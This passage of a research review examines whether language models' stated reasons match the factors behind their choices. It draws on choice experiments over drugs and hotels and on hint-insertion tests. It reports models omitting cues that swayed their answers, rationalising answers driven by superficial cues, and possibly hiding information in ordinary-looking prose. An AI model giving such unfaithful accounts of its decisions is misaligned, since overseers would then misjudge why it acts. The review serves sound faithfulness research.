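# Do language models' one-reason explanations match the many factors that drive their answers?

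## What a one-reason explanation claims

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, with each piece depending on everything before it. People use these models to answer questions and to make choices, such as which applicant to interview or which treatment to prefer, and they can ask a model for the reason behind its choice. A self-explanation is any account a model gives of its own answer, whether before or after the answer. The stated reason is the factor or factors that account cites, and often there is only one. Yet when researchers change the details of an input one by one, they find that several details shift the answer, including some the model never cites. How serious this mismatch is depends on what a one-reason explanation claims.

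In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked language models which of two drugs would better improve a patient's outcome over five years. Each drug had a low, medium or high level of efficacy, adherence (whether patients keep taking it), safety and durability. Neither drug was better on every attribute, so the model always faced a trade-off. It had to reply on a single line with the letter of its chosen drug and one attribute, such as "A. Efficacy."

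A reader can take that word in three ways. It may mean that efficacy was a factor, so the model would have been less likely to pick A if the two drugs had been equally effective. It may mean that efficacy was the largest of the four factors. Or it may mean that efficacy was the only factor, and that safety, adherence and durability made no difference.

Some of these claims are much easier to refute by experiment than others. The claim that efficacy was a factor is false only if changing efficacy has no effect on the answer. The claim that it was the largest factor is false if another attribute has a bigger effect, and the claim that it was the only factor is false if another attribute has any effect. A critic who takes the reply to mean "the only factor" and a defender who takes it to mean "a factor" can therefore look at the same data and disagree about whether the reply was true.

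What a one-reason explanation claims depends partly on the question, so the explanation can't be graded without knowing what was asked. Freedman and Toni's prompt asks for "the single most important attribute for that choice" and forbids any further comment. Under that prompt, the answer "Efficacy" claims that efficacy was the largest factor and leaves open whether other factors counted. Omitting them doesn't make the answer false, because the prompt requires the omission. If the prompt had asked for everything that affected the choice, the same one-word answer would be an error. An open "why?" falls somewhere in between, because it doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

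A true reason can still mislead. *Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose program denies a loan to a woman who earns €50,000 a year. The bank truthfully tells her that she would have got the loan if she earned €100,000, but it may also be true that a man earning €50,000 would have got it. The bank can choose which fact to give her, and it has an obvious motive to choose the first. Asher and colleagues therefore say that a fair explanation must reveal any prejudicial factor, as well as clear up whatever puzzled the person who asked. By that standard, an omitted factor may be the one she most needed to hear about even if its effect on the decision was small.

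### Influence, mention and faithfulness

The influence of a feature is how much the model's answer changes when that feature changes and the rest of the input stays fixed. A feature with influence is a driver, and the main driver is the one with the most. Influence comes in degrees, which a test misses if it checks only whether the model's top answer changed. As Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) show in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, such a test counts a shift in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% but misses one from 1% to 49%. They instead measure the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability across all possible answers. With two possible answers, this equals the size of the change in either one's probability.

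An explanation mentions a feature only if it cites the feature as a reason; simply repeating the feature doesn't count. As Siegel and colleagues point out, an explanation that copied the whole input would include every feature that drove the answer without showing which ones mattered.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of the other two terms. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. "Efficacy" is a highly plausible reason for choosing a drug, and it would be just as plausible if the model had picked whichever drug came first. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality at all. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. In *From Plausible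 to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note that a model can get an answer wrong and still faithfully report the reasoning that led to it.

Researchers disagree about how much a faithful explanation has to include. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate. An explanation that cites only "efficacy" fails that test if safety was also causally important, whatever the prompt asked for. They don't require an explanation to spell out every internal computation, and they call text that merely omits a memorised shortcut "lossy, not false". They reserve "actively misleading" for text that describes a different decision process from the one the model used.

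Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that omits a factor may be only incomplete, not unfaithful. A model's computation is spread across a large network, so describing it in a few sentences means leaving things out. Jacovi and Goldberg had made the related point years earlier that every explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a yes-or-no test of faithfulness will keep returning "no". They called for measuring faithfulness by degree instead.

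It is hard to assess one-reason explanations without distinguishing incomplete ones from unfaithful ones. If every omission counts as unfaithful, then every one-reason explanation of a choice with two important drivers fails, and we learn nothing about the model from that failure. But incompleteness does not excuse every omission, because the omitted factor is sometimes the main driver.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, report a case in which a user gave the model Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked it to pick two and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model picked it in 30 of 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's fame. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in 4 of 30. Position mattered far more than fame, and it is less clear whether fame mattered at all.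 Picking two of the 14 shows at random would include any given show about 4 times in 30, so fame gave *Phineas and Ferb* no visible advantage at the end of the list. However, the last place may carry a penalty that fame partly offset, and the two counts are not enough to rule this out. The stated reason either ranked the factors wrongly or named one that played no part. To find out which, researchers would need to vary the show's fame while keeping its position the same.

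### Describing a decision and taking part in it

Siegel and colleagues distinguish two properties that are both called faithfulness. A text has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model made its decision. Causal faithfulness also requires that the answer depend on the reasoning text the model wrote. Only text that comes before the answer can meet this requirement. The usual example is a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer.

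In the drug task the letter comes first. The word "Efficacy" therefore cannot have helped to produce the "A" and can only describe the choice. (Freedman and Toni also ran models in a setting where they reasoned before replying, and that reasoning may have shaped both the letter and the word.)

A reason that the model writes after answering can be perfectly accurate even though the answer did not depend on it. An answer can also depend heavily on reasoning text that would not inform a reader, since, as Siegel and colleagues warn, a model might use words in a sense of its own or hide information in ordinary-looking prose. Zaman and Srivastava report an intermediate case, in which hints that the reasoning text never named still affected the answer, partly through that text. Showing that the answer depends on the reasoning therefore does not show that the reasoning names the factors behind the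 answer.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) also asks whether the true cause of a decision enters the computation that writes the explanation, which it distinguishes from the computation that makes the decision. A stated reason can be right even if the true cause does not enter. People generally prefer effective drugs, so a model could learn from human writing to reply "Efficacy" to any question of this kind. It would often be correct, as a stranger's guess would be. One correct reply cannot reveal this, but a long run of choices in which the main driver keeps changing can at least expose a stock answer, because the reply would stay the same when the driver changed.

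### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model's choice between drugs A and B follows a weighted sum, the form Freedman and Toni fitted to their models' choices. Each attribute's contribution to the log-odds of A is the difference between the two drugs' levels on that attribute, multiplied by a weight. The log-odds of A are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and positive log-odds favour A.

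| Attribute | Gap (A minus B) | Weight per level | Contribution | Probability of A if the gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | +2 | 0.6 | +1.2 | 0.69 |
| Safety | +1 | 1.0 | +1.0 | 0.73 |
| Adherence | +1 | 0.4 | +0.4 | 0.83 |
| Durability | −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.93 |

The contributions sum to +2.0. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns a sum s into a probability, so the model chooses A with probability 0.88. Setting both drugs to the same level on an attribute makes its contribution zero. With efficacy removed this way, the sum is +0.8 and the probability of choosing A is 0.69.

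When the model replies "A. Efficacy.", it names a real factor, since removing efficacy lowers the probability of A by 0.19. Efficacy is also the largest factor, but it supplies only 1.2 of the 2.6 in contributions favouring A, or 46%, so more than half of the support for A comes from attributes that the reply leaves out. Without efficacy, the model still prefers A, with a probability of 0.69. Durability also affects the choice, but it favours B, and asking the model why it chose A doesn't prompt it to mention durability.

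"Most important" is ambiguous in another way. Safety has the largest weight per level, and over many pairs of drugs it might well be the main driver more often than efficacy. Efficacy contributes most here only because the drugs differ by two levels on it. Freedman and Toni's prompt refers to "that choice", so the contribution is the right thing to compare, but "safety" could be a fair answer to a looser question.

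The margin is the gap between the largest and second-largest contributions to the chosen side, here 1.2 minus 1.0, or 0.2. If the model had named safety, it would have ranked the two factors wrongly, but only by this small margin. An experimenter who has to estimate the weights could also get the order wrong. With an estimated weight of 0.49 instead of 0.6, efficacy would contribute 0.98 and safety would rank first. Such errors could also affect Freedman and Toni's overall result, in which the named attribute matched the estimated main driver in 61% of replies.

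Removing efficacy and safety together lowers the sum to −0.2, which reduces the probability of A to 0.45, so the model leans to B. The model therefore favors A as long as at least one of the two attributes remains. This is overdetermination, in which several factors contribute to an outcome but none is necessary on its own. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a stock example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If either had held back, the bottle would still have broken. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes that both causes played a role even though the outcome did not depend on either one alone. In the drug example, a test that removed one attribute at a time and recorded only which drug the model chose would find no drivers.

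The test works here if it compares probabilities. Mueller, writing about parts inside a network, observes that when several causes produce the same effect, they generally add to one another, so each has a measurable effect. The attributes in the example also add up this way. Over a hundred replies, the model would choose A about 88 times with the efficacy gap in place and about 69 times without it. Comparing a single reply before the change with a single reply after it would most likely show no difference.

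Single removals can also make a factor look like the whole story. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) gives a toy program that adds up three features worth 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 and outputs "yes" if the total reaches 0.5. Suppose all three are present. Removing the large feature flips the output, and removing either small one does not. The large feature therefore looks like the sole cause. But by itself it reaches only 0.4, and the output would be "no". The test found what was necessary and missed what was sufficient. (Asher and colleagues use "overdetermined" in another sense, for a decision that any of several separate changes would reverse, like the refused loan.)

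All of these sums assume that contributions add, but factors often interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the presence of another. Karvonen and colleagues found an example in Gemma-3-27B, which kept misstating the range of numbers that a short piece of code could return. The code's two parameters were named "max" and "min". The model made the mistake about 87% of the time with both names in place, 17% with only "min" kept, 7% with only "max" kept, and about 3% with neutral names for both. If the two effects added up on the log-odds scale, the error rate with both names would have been about a third.

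"Because of the name *max*" is a badly incomplete explanation of that mistake. There is no uncontroversial way to divide the effect among the factors, since most of it comes from their combination. Explanations that score each part of an input separately assume, among other things, that the parts contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg list but decline to endorse. Karvonen and colleagues avoided the problem by describing the cause more broadly, as names that suggest a range, which is a good single reason. The number of factors behind a choice depends partly on how finely someone divides them.

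If m features influence a choice, an explanation limited to one of them can cite at most 1/m of the total, which caps any score that counts mentions. In the drug example the cap is a quarter, even though efficacy carries 46% of the support for A. A low score therefore mostly reflects this limit and is no sign that the model concealed anything. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, treat this as a general trade-off in which short explanations miss influential features and long ones include features that had no influence. They ask models for concise and for comprehensive explanations and score performance across both.

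### Which evidence bears on which claim

Choice experiments vary the attributes at random and fit a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the choices. They estimate how much every attribute contributed, so they can test whether the factor named in the explanation contributed most. Other tests add a word or hint to the input. If the addition changes the answer, the explanation should mention it. These tests detect omissions well but reveal little about how the remaining factors rank. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a more demanding test, comparing the actual effect of each concept in a question with the effect that the model's explanations imply.

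Planted hints may not resemble the features that sway models in ordinary use, so researchers also look for features that shift answers but that explanations rarely or never mention. Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to the output, and other techniques trace the computation inside the network. Both can indicate whether a stated reason corresponds to something the model used, although interaction and redundancy among features limit what they can show.

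A more practical test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. An incomplete reason can pass this test if the factor it names has most of the influence on the answer. Researchers can also ask models to weigh every factor instead of giving one reason, or train them to do so. This is the most direct way to find out how much of the mismatch between explanations and the factors behind answers comes from asking for one reason and how much from the model.

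## Choice experiments that compare the named factor with estimated weights

When a model picks a drug and gives "Efficacy" as its reason, checking whether efficacy was the main driver requires an estimate of how much each attribute contributed. A single choice can't provide that estimate, because if the more effective drug is also safer, either attribute could explain the choice. Market researchers had the same problem with shoppers and developed conjoint analysis to solve it. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) explains that the method treats a product as a bundle of attributes and assumes that people choose the bundle with the greatest total value. Researchers then use many choices to estimate the value of each attribute, called its part-worth. Early versions asked people to rate whole products one at a time. The choice-based version, which Louviere and Woodworth proposed, asks them to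 pick one product from several, as a shopper would.

Hotels with high guest ratings tend to charge more, so records of real bookings mix the effects of price and rating. In an experiment, the researcher sets each attribute at random, or uses every combination of levels, so that high prices appear as often with poor ratings as with good ones. A regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the choices.

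Language models are convenient subjects for choice experiments because they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), for instance, fits a choice model to infer how much models would pay for features of a hotel room. To study explanations, researchers also ask the model for its reason and compare it with the estimated weights.

### Freedman and Toni's experiment

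Freedman and Toni generated 400 problems to fit a surrogate model and another 100 to test it. Each problem is a trade-off between four attributes, and they presented the same problems in three themes, one of which is the choice between drugs. In the policy theme, the model chooses a policy for a community based on effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation. In the software theme, it chooses software for a small engineering team based on capability, ease of adoption, reliability and maintainability. They kept the goals vague so that no option is plainly correct.

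Each problem appeared in four versions, which combined two orders of the attributes with both ways of assigning the options to the labels A and B. The researchers sampled three replies to each version. For each theme and model setting, this gave 4,800 replies for fitting and 1,200 for testing. They ran GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B with and without "thinking" (reasoning before the reply), for a total of eight settings. The comparison isolates the effect of thinking less well for the GPT-5 and Ministral models, because the GPT-5 models "without thinking" still ran at their minimal reasoning effort and the two Ministral settings are separately trained versions of the model.

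For each theme and setting they fitted a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

This is the weighted sum from the worked example, where p is the probability that the model chooses A, each d is the gap between the options on one attribute, and each β is that attribute's weight. The constant β₀ captures any general lean towards A. The main driver is the attribute whose contribution most favours the option the surrogate predicts.

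| Theme | Surrogate predicts the model's choice | Named attribute is the main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9% | 57.4% |
| Policy | 83.2% | 69.7% |
| Software | 80.0% | 55.9% |
| All three | 80.4% | 61.0% |

The fitted weights help predict the choices. A rule that weighted all four attributes equally predicted 69.2% of choices on the test problems, and a rule that picked the option that was better on more attributes predicted 63.4%.

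The match between the named attribute and the main driver averaged 61.0% but varied widely. It was 85.2% for GPT-5-mini with thinking on policy and 36.8% for GPT-5-nano without thinking on software. With thinking, the match was better in all three themes for both GPT-5 models and Qwen. For Ministral, it was worse in all three, and the surrogate also predicted the model's choices less well.

To test whether the models were just naming attributes at random, Freedman and Toni replaced durability in the drug theme with an attribute irrelevant to patients, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named the irrelevant attribute in only 0.2% to 0.3% of replies, and the surrogate ranked it as the main driver in only 1% to 2% of cases. The replies are therefore sensible, but anyone who knows what drugs are for would also avoid naming the label border,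 so this control can't show whether the models were reporting on their decisions or making good guesses about them.

They also showed the same model the two options in a fresh conversation, with no record of its choice, and asked it to score from 0 to 1 how decisive each attribute difference was. The highest-scoring attribute matched the main driver 61.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the reason the model gave for its own choice. On this evidence, having just made the decision gave the model no visible advantage in explaining it. Both conversations used the same network, with the same general tendencies, but the model had a harder job in the second one because it didn't know which option it had chosen.

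Freedman and Toni also tested whether the attributes that the surrogate identifies as main drivers affect the model's choices. They either removed an attribute from the prompt or set it to "medium" for both options, then checked whether the model's choice changed. In GPT-5-mini's drug choices, altering attributes that the surrogate ranked higher changed the choice more often.

The most useful comparison comes from the 314 cases, across three model-and-theme pairs, in which the stated reason differed from the surrogate's main driver. Removing the main driver changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, while removing the stated attribute changed it in 36.0%. Equalising the attributes instead changed the choice in 59.6% and 30.6% of cases, respectively. The surrogate was usually better than the stated reason at identifying which attribute mattered more.

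The 36.0% suggests that many of these stated reasons were real factors that the model had ranked too high. The figure is probably inflated, though, because some choices would have changed with nothing removed. Across the whole experiment, two replies to the same problem in different versions or samples made the same choice in only 73% of pairs.

In another test, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, both without thinking, chose between 12-month plans for protecting a hospital from cyberattacks. The plans had six attributes, including threat reduction, speed of deployment and continuity of service. The surrogate predicted 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0% of Qwen's, while the named attribute matched the main driver in 64.4% of GPT-5-mini's replies and 56.0% of Qwen's. Setting one attribute to "medium" for both plans changed the stated reason more often than the choice. Depending on the attribute,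 GPT-5-mini's choice changed in 9% to 24% of cases and its stated reason in 17% to 43%. A changed reason may be correct, because an attribute that is the same in both plans can't explain the choice between them.

### How much of the mismatch is close calls

Part of the 39% mismatch rate comes from cases in which the top two attributes contributed almost equally. Freedman and Toni sorted the replies by the margin between those two attributes. The stated reason differed from the main driver in 42.0% of replies in the quarter with the smallest margins, compared with 11.0% in the quarter with the largest.

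If disagreement in the middle two quarters falls between these two figures, overall disagreement is between 19% and 34%, and the closest quarter of cases accounts for about 30% to 56% of it. Near-ties are therefore a large part of the mismatch but not all of it, because a model that misreported only near-ties would make almost no errors in the quarter with the clearest main drivers.

That range is lower than 39% because the margin analysis uses the factor that most favoured the choice the model actually made. The headline figure is based on the factor that most favoured the choice the surrogate predicted, and the surrogate was wrong about 19.6% of choices. If the surrogate predicts B and the model picks A, the headline rule selects whatever most favours B, so the reply counts as a mismatch when the model reasonably names something in favour of A. The margin analysis is the fairer test of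 an explanation, so the 61.0% understates how well the stated reasons did.

However, the task is easier than it looks. If drug A beats drug B only on safety, anyone who reads the prompt can say why the model picked A, and such cases are common in this design. Suppose that the levels are evenly distributed, every weight is positive, and a respondent names at random one of the attributes on which its chosen option is better. It would name the attribute that contributed most 59% of the time if it always chose the option with more advantages, and 77% of the time if it ignored the number of advantages when choosing. The models' choices fall between these extremes, so random naming would score around 70%. The models score between 66% and 81% on the same measure, so they may be doing little better than a careful reader who knows which option the model chose but not how it weighs the attributes.

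Large margins tend to occur where only one attribute favours the chosen option, so the right answer is often the only candidate. This makes it more notable that the models still named something else in 11.0% of replies at these margins.

The choice of surrogate matters less. Freedman and Toni tried one with separate weights for one-level and two-level gaps, and another that worked like a lookup table with an entry for every combination of gaps. The named attribute matched the main driver in 60.9% and 60.5% of replies, nearly the same as before. But the lookup table and the original regression gave different main drivers in 7% of cases across the three themes, and in 11% of the drug cases, so no explanation could match both surrogates every time.

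### The hotel audit

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) reports a larger conjoint experiment on twelve models, including small open models and several from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model read a traveller's request and five hotel cards, recommended one hotel and gave a reason of one or two sentences. The cards varied in guest rating, number of reviews, date of the latest review, price, chain membership, eco-certification and whether the management replied to reviews, and their order was also random. The main experiment gave each model 3,024 of these choices, spread over three kinds of traveller and nine wordings of the request.

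Two of the three authors, Baig and Ali, disclose that they work for Fandaqah, a travel and hospitality company that also provided the computing resources. The results are of commercial interest to anyone who wants an assistant to recommend a particular hotel.

Their main measure is the average marginal component effect, which comes from political science. It is the change in a hotel's probability of being recommended when one attribute moves from one level to another, averaged over all the random combinations of the other attributes. Raising the rating from 3.9 to 4.3 adds 10.1 percentage points, and raising it from 3.9 to 4.7 adds 31.6. With five hotels to choose from, the average hotel is recommended 20% of the time. Since the three ratings are equally common, hotels with those ratings are recommended about 6%, 16% and 38% of the time. These effects are in percentage points, so readers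 can compare them directly across models, unlike the weights in a logistic regression. Baig and colleagues divide each factor's largest effect by the sum of all the factors' largest effects to get its share of the total.

| Factor | Comparison | Effect on the chance of a recommendation | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest rating | 4.7 against 3.9 | +31.6 points | 35.7% |
| Price | $249 against $129 | −30.0 | 33.8% |
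| Eco-certification | present against absent | +11.6 | 13.1% |
| Number of reviews | 2,100 against 45 | +8.3 | 9.4% |
| List position | fifth against first | −3.7 | 4.1% |
| Chain membership | chain against independent | −1.8 | 2.0% |
| Latest review | 3 days old against 11 months | +1.6 | 1.7% |
| Management replies | present against absent | +0.1 | 0.1% |

The study used a list of keywords to count how often each model's explanations mentioned each factor, then compared the ranking by mentions with the ranking by influence. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 across models, with a median of about 0.69. The models mostly mentioned the factors that influenced their recommendations, but there were systematic exceptions. Explanations mentioned list position at most 0.7% of the time and rarely mentioned the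 number of reviews, although both affected the recommendations. Brand showed the opposite pattern, with one model mentioning it in 55% of its explanations although chain membership supplied 2.0% of the total influence.

A model can't justify recommending a hotel by saying it was first on the list, so one would expect its explanations not to mention position. Baig and colleagues express the effect of position in dollars. A $120 price increase counts against a hotel by 30.0 points, or about a quarter of a point per dollar, and the first hotel's average lead over the other four is about 2.9 points, so being listed first is worth about $12 a night. But most of the models barely responded to position, and one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. If the twelve models count equally, Gemini accounts for roughly three quarters of the average effect. Its explanations therefore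 left out a major influence on its choices, whereas the omission matters little for most of the other models.

The brand result is also less clear than it first appears, because the 55% comes from a single model and the 2.0% from all twelve together. Brand could matter in many individual choices and still have an average effect near zero, if it helps in some and hurts in others. There is a hint of this in the audit, where chain membership counted against a hotel when the traveller was an eco-conscious couple but made no measurable difference when the traveller was on business. Keyword matching would also count an explanation that called the winner "a well-located chain hotel" as a mention of brand, even if it gave other reasons for the choice.

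The rank correlations compare totals, so they can show that a model cites price about as much as price matters overall even if it cites price in all the wrong cases. Freedman and Toni compare the stated reason with the main driver for each choice, which is the comparison someone needs to judge a single explanation.

Two details of the audit call for caution. The researchers predicted that chain membership would help a hotel, found that it hurt, and still list the prediction as supported. Also, when they repeated 108 of the choices five times each, eight of the eleven models tested gave identical answers every time, even at a setting that normally makes output vary. Very strong preferences could explain this, but it is surprising for choices among five hotels with mixed strengths. The main effects seem more reliable. They hardly changed between wordings, and asking for the reason before the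 recommendation shifted them by at most 0.8 points.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

Both experiments treat a choice as a sum of weighted factors. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption well because it uses every combination of attributes instead of a random sample. The researchers, who work at the company Malt, paired 10,800 invented freelancer profiles with each of 16 project descriptions and had Gemini 2.0 Flash score all 172,800 pairs on a ten-point scale. Too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points, having no track record on the platform lowered it by 1.2, and a poor match in skills lowered it by 0.7. A weighted sum accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. A random forest, which can also capture the effects of combinations of attributes, accounted for 93%, so the weighted sum summarizes the scores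 well here.

The remaining few per cent can still matter. On average, an Arabic-sounding name made no detectable difference to a man's score. But when the candidate otherwise matched the project perfectly, the name lowered the score by 0.026 points, and when the candidate lacked experience, it reduced the penalty by 0.071. These effects are tiny on a ten-point scale, but they show how an attribute can have no average effect and still affect most individual scores. A study that compared explanations only with average weights would count an explanation as correct for leaving out the name.

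A straight-line weight can also miss a large effect. Gemini lowered freelancers' scores by 0.3 to 0.6 points for charging either more or less than the client's budget. Hoffmann and colleagues detected this because they gave each price level its own weight. A single weight for price would have averaged the effects of charging more and charging less, and could have made price look almost irrelevant. Gemini's own comments described the effect better than a single weight would have. For example, it wrote that a low rate "may indicate limited experience". Hoffmann and colleagues asked for a comment with every score but did not check the comments against the weights.

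Models may make some decisions by applying rules in order rather than by adding up weighted factors. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports shopping experiments with 17 models, in which price mattered less when the products' ratings differed. The paper suggests that the models follow something like a ranked set of rules, with ratings first and price second. If a model strictly followed these rules, "I chose it for its rating" would be a complete explanation whenever the ratings differed. But a weighted sum fitted to all the choices would still give price some weight, so the explanation would wrongly appear incomplete.

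Two reasonable methods can rank different factors first, even with the same data. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026), people chose which of several hypothetical assembly members would represent them better. Political party mattered more than concern about the climate when measured by average marginal component effects (shares of 0.28 and 0.22), but less when measured by a fitted weighted distance (0.19 and 0.34). The methods measure slightly different things, since the first averages the effect of any mismatch and the second also accounts for how large the mismatch is. Whether a respondent who said "party" was right would therefore depend on the method.

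### General principles and particular choices

Related studies compare a model's stated preferences (what it says it values) with its revealed preferences (what its choices imply). They usually ask about the model's values or priorities in general rather than why it made a given choice. A model could describe its general priorities badly and still explain individual decisions well.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models to endorse or reject a principle, then put them in situations where the principle applied. In one pair, the general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and the specific case involves a self-driving car that can swerve. The probability of following the principle shifted between the general question and the specific cases by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some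 of the pairs don't test consistency very well. In one, the model is asked whether people in general put looks before money when choosing a partner, then has to choose between two women as a man named Peter. Peter's tastes can differ from those of people in general without contradicting the model's first answer.

Such results depend heavily on which answers the models are allowed to give. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models rank 16 values by comparing them in pairs, then inferred a second ranking from their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side in both tasks, the two rankings from one large Llama model correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "equal" or "depends" in the value comparisons, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only the comparisons in which it had a clear preference remained. When those answers were also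 allowed in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to zero or below for many models, because they often declined to choose and left few choices from which to infer a ranking.

Freedman and Toni's prompt has no such option. A model with two equally important reasons has to name one, and the surrogate may pick the other. The result from Mahajan and colleagues suggests that some of the disagreement at small margins would disappear if models could reply that two attributes mattered about equally. Such replies would also be more useful to the person reading them.

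Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, come closer to testing explanations of actual decisions. They gave four models medical cases, such as possible heart disease or a child with a fever, and asked them to diagnose the patient as ill or not ill, or to refer the decision to someone else. They separately asked how likely the illness was. From the two answers they could estimate how each model weighed its possible mistakes against each other. For instance, if missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, "ill" is a better choice than "not ill" whenever the probability of illness is above 10%.

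Yamin and colleagues then asked the models for these cost ratios directly. The models tended to report a higher relative cost for a missed illness than their decisions implied. The reported costs predicted a model's decision in 24% to 60% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the question concerned a specific case. The fitted costs did so in 61% to 82%. The comparison favours the fitted costs because the researchers estimated them from the same decisions they used for scoring, but a model that reported its priorities accurately should still have done better than 24%.

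Their results also raise a doubt about the weights themselves. When the researchers added a probability of illness to the prompt, even one the model had given earlier, the implied costs changed substantially and the models became less inclined to refer the decision. The models didn't seem to have one fixed set of priorities. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, reach a similar conclusion about models that estimate what a person would pay for various items. The difference between two such prices should equal the payment that would make the person willing to swap one item for the other, but the models' answers didn't meet this condition. If the weights depend on the prompt's wording, an explanation can only be accurate about the decision as that prompt framed it.

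### What invented options cannot show

Drugs described by four words and hotels described by eight lines are much simpler than most things people ask about. Experiments can get closer to real use by starting from realistic material and changing it slightly. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) uses a mock shopping site, shuffles eight products on the page, adds tags such as "Sponsored" at random, and makes small changes to prices, ratings and review counts that keep the products believable. The resulting weights apply to a more natural task, but over a narrower range of prices and ratings.

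Weights from one kind of task may not carry over to another. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different government policies. The fitted preferences predicted 94% of new choices. The researchers then told the models that if their essay or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund one of those outcomes. Work done for a highly ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of improving, since urging them to do well produced the better version 76.8% of the time. A model whose explanations match its weights in a multiple-choice experiment may therefore explain itself better or worse in other work.

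Sometimes the attributes of the options explain very little of a model's choices. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, asked models playing a patient, a physician or an operations manager to choose between ways of running an emergency department. The options differed in waiting time and in the opening hours of a minor injuries unit. The choices depended largely on which option came first. Knowing the waiting times and opening hours improved predictions, compared with knowing the order alone, in only two of the six combinations of model and role.

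A reason such as "shorter waits" could then have played no part in the choice. Freedman and Toni's method is poorly suited to detecting this in a single reply. Showing every problem in both orders keeps a preference for option A from distorting the average weights, but their rule for picking the main driver considers only the four attributes. If a model chose A because it came first, the rule would still pick one of the four, and the model's stated reason might match it.

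The same limit applies to anything else that the researchers didn't vary or didn't count. The 40 neutral names that Baig and colleagues gave their hotels, such as Hotel Arden and Hotel Calloway, had a small but statistically clear effect on which hotel the models recommended. The researchers had expected the names to make no difference.

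## Tests that add a word or hint and check whether the explanation cites it

Choice experiments need thousands of answers about specially built options. A test that adds a word or hint can start from an ordinary question and needs only the model's explanation and its answers with and without the addition.

### Biasing cues, inserted words and hints

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked models multiple-choice questions with cues that favoured one answer. Some prompts attributed that answer to an expert, while others included worked examples whose correct answers followed a pattern. Young (2026), describing the study in *Lie to Me*, says the cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) says the reasoning rationalised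 answers that came from superficial cues.

Zaman and Srivastava repeated this kind of test on three small models. When a cue switched the answer, the chain of thought left it out at least 80% of the time, for every model, task and type of cue. The model that judged the chains of thought found only 31% of the mentions that the researchers found by hand, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were genuine. The missed and false mentions roughly cancel out in the total, but the judge's verdict on any single chain of thought is very unreliable.

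Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, inserted words instead of hints. They trained T5-base, a small language model, to answer questions and explain its answers. In one task, the model reads a description of a scene and decides whether a second sentence follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. One scene showed a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, and the second sentence was "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neither" and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the model switched to "contradiction", but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the inserted word.

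For each question, Atanasova and colleagues tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs, as well as words from a second model they had trained to find insertions that change the answer. In 31% to 59% of questions, depending on the task and the training setup, at least one insertion changed the answer without appearing in the explanation. The rate for a typical insertion is lower, because a question counts as a failure if even one insertion does this. They note that a longer search could raise the share of questions that fail.

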